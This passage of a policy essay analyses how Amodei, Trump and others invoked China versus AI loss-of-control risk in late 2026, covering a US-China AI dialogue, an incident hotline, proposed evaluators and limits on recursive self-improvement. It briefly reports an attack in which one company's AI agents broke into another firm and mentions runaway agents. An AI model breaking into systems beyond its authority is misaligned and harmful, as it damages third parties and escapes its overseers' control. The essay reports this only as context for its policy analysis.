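Despite the hostility, the two governments agreed after Xi met Trump in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Axios, September 2026). They planned another exchange by November. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, published on the left-wing American site Common Dreams, criticized the summit for producing little of substance on AI and focusing mostly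 on trade and resources. That criticism is fair if the aim was to limit AI development. A hotline for incidents can still be useful, since each government may need to know quickly whether an attack came from the other's army or from a company's runaway agents.

### The second essay

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thought that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so that asking only whether to build it misses much of the problem. He proposed that Congress base a law on five principles:

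- companies assess the risks of their models;
- companies test the models and undergo audits;
- outside evaluators work inside the companies;
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the law provides for pacing the frontier of AI.

He reportedly suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it lets a new model help build its successor, and Anthropic reportedly delayed its own next model by six weeks. If the reports are right, the suggested wait would be about as long as the review in the order that Trump refused to sign in May. But it would apply to a model's use inside the company that built it, so it would interfere more directly with the company's research. It would also apply to each new model, so the delays could add up over several generations.

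Amodei's views on state law also differ from those of the trade groups that had cited China in 2025. In the passages of the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability for the harm they cause. He was therefore willing to face stricter rules at home without asking whether Chinese companies would face them.

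Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, and suspects that he would not. Amodei's reasons support that suspicion, since the second and third would still apply if Beijing agreed to stop.

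The second essay presents China mostly as a problem that policy can manage. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that worries about China must be weighed against the need for safety, and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei supported three chip bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also repeated that the United States should seek agreement with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the incident hotline.

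### Four uses of China

In these months people cited China in support of at least four different conclusions.

| How the speaker used China | Who did so | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| As a limit on slowing | Amodei | Pacing that goes no further than the lead allows |
| As a reason for controls | Amodei | Restrictions on chips and equipment, and protection against theft and distillation |
| As a reason to talk | Amodei | Testing, common standards and perhaps limits on recursive self-improvement |
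| As a reason not to slow at all | Trump | No deliberate slowdown |

Amodei and Trump largely agreed that the United States was ahead and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But Amodei saw the American lead as time that democracies could use, while Trump saw it only as something they could lose. Anthropic had sounded closer to Trump in May, when it wrote that the main task for democracies was to "avoid squandering our advantage". By September its chief executive was proposing to give up some of that advantage for the sake of safety.

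The second and third uses are hard to combine. Kumari reports that Amodei thought any agreement with China would need strong verification, or would have to be so limited that cheating could not give one side an "existential military advantage". He set out options of varying ambition, in which governments could ban certain dangerous uses of AI, test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder because the temptation to cheat would be enormous.

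Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian, a grave danger and a military threat to other countries' existence. He thinks the case for export controls may be sound but shouldn't come first in an appeal for partnership. He would instead stress what both sides could lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

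Two weeks later Beijing agreed to a dialogue, so his prediction was too pessimistic about whether talks would start, though he could still be right about how far they will go. Falcucci also cites research showing that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, and American negotiators will need public support for any agreement that requires concessions.

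### Too little slowing, or any at all

*AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), from the conservative American site The Patriot Post, says that Amodei's own argument explains why the slowdown he wants is nearly impossible. Critics who want much more caution can make the same complaint. If companies can slow down only as far as the US lead allows, and every new Chinese model seems to shrink that lead, there may never be a good time to slow down.

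This criticism is right about Amodei's larger hope of gaining an extra one or two years, since a seven-month lead would not allow that unless Chinese labs slowed down too. But it is mostly wrong about his smaller measures. The lead could cover a six-week delay several times over, and evaluators inside a company might cause almost no delay. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei supposes, especially because Chinese labs might not push AI much further if they had nobody to follow. If that's right, Amodei's limit would take effect later than he expects.

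Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objected that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he included evaluators in his proposed law. If Congress passed it, the law would answer much of Karpf's objection. Mowshowitz reports that the voluntary version was already falling short by December, because companies were withholding full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property.

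People who opposed any slowdown sided with Trump. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British opinion magazine UnHerd, Leavy (2026) wrote that Trump had "rightly declared" that whoever wins AI wins. The charge that the plan is a gift would be serious if American labs stopped for longer than their lead while Chinese labs carried on at full speed. Amodei's plan explicitly rules that out, so the charge requires a further belief, such as that companies would slow down more than they intended, that Chinese labs are closer than they look, or that even a slightly smaller lead would be a disaster. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could probably regulate its own companies and stay ahead without any agreement with Beijing.

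Common Dreams rejects the idea of the race. It calls the threat from China a "performative manipulation" that executives and officials use to sell an unpopular technology. The record of lobbying before 2026 gives that charge some support, but the charge doesn't explain Amodei's September essay well. An executive inventing a Chinese threat to avoid restrictions would have had little reason to propose them in the same text.

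### What the months after July show

Executives' statements after the attack count against the strongest version of the replacement hypothesis, that race framing had made misalignment impossible to discuss. Within weeks, executives who had spent years talking about China were talking about loss of control, and two of the largest companies had endorsed a letter about slowing down. A weaker version is still plausible, since race talk may well have crowded out the subject until the attack brought it back. Altman's statements from this period look like the reverse of his 2024 op-ed, because they mention loss of control but not China. He may choose one danger at a time to suit the moment, as he seems to have done before.

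The addition hypothesis best describes Amodei, as it did before the attack. He discussed both dangers in September and November, and gave misalignment as the reason for changing course.

The evidence on the limit hypothesis is mixed. Amodei stated the limit openly when he tied the permissible slowdown to the lead over China. But he asked for more than he had in June because he had become more worried about misalignment and was willing to accept more delay, and neither reason concerned the lead. The race therefore limited his proposals but did not determine how close they came to that limit. Binding American companies to evaluators and speed limits without waiting for Beijing also goes further than the hypothesis predicts. If Anthropic did hold back a model for six weeks, it gave something up for the sake of caution, which is stronger evidence than writing an essay about it. Trump fits the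 hypothesis more closely, since he accepted audits and a hotline but refused to slow down.

One episode can't settle any of this, because the attack, the apparent acceleration of AI research, the employees' letter and Anthropic's share sale all fell within a few months, and any of them could have changed what an executive wanted to say. After agents from one leading company had broken into another firm, a chief executive who talked only about China would have looked evasive, so even one who cared little about misalignment had a reason to mention it.

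If Altman and Hassabis still raise loss of control before Congress after a year without a large incident, that would be better evidence that the change of 2026 was more than a reaction to bad news. Their companies' treatment of the outside evaluators is an earlier test, because it requires the companies to give something up after the headlines have faded. Mowshowitz's report of restricted access suggests that the companies had begun to cooperate less within three months.
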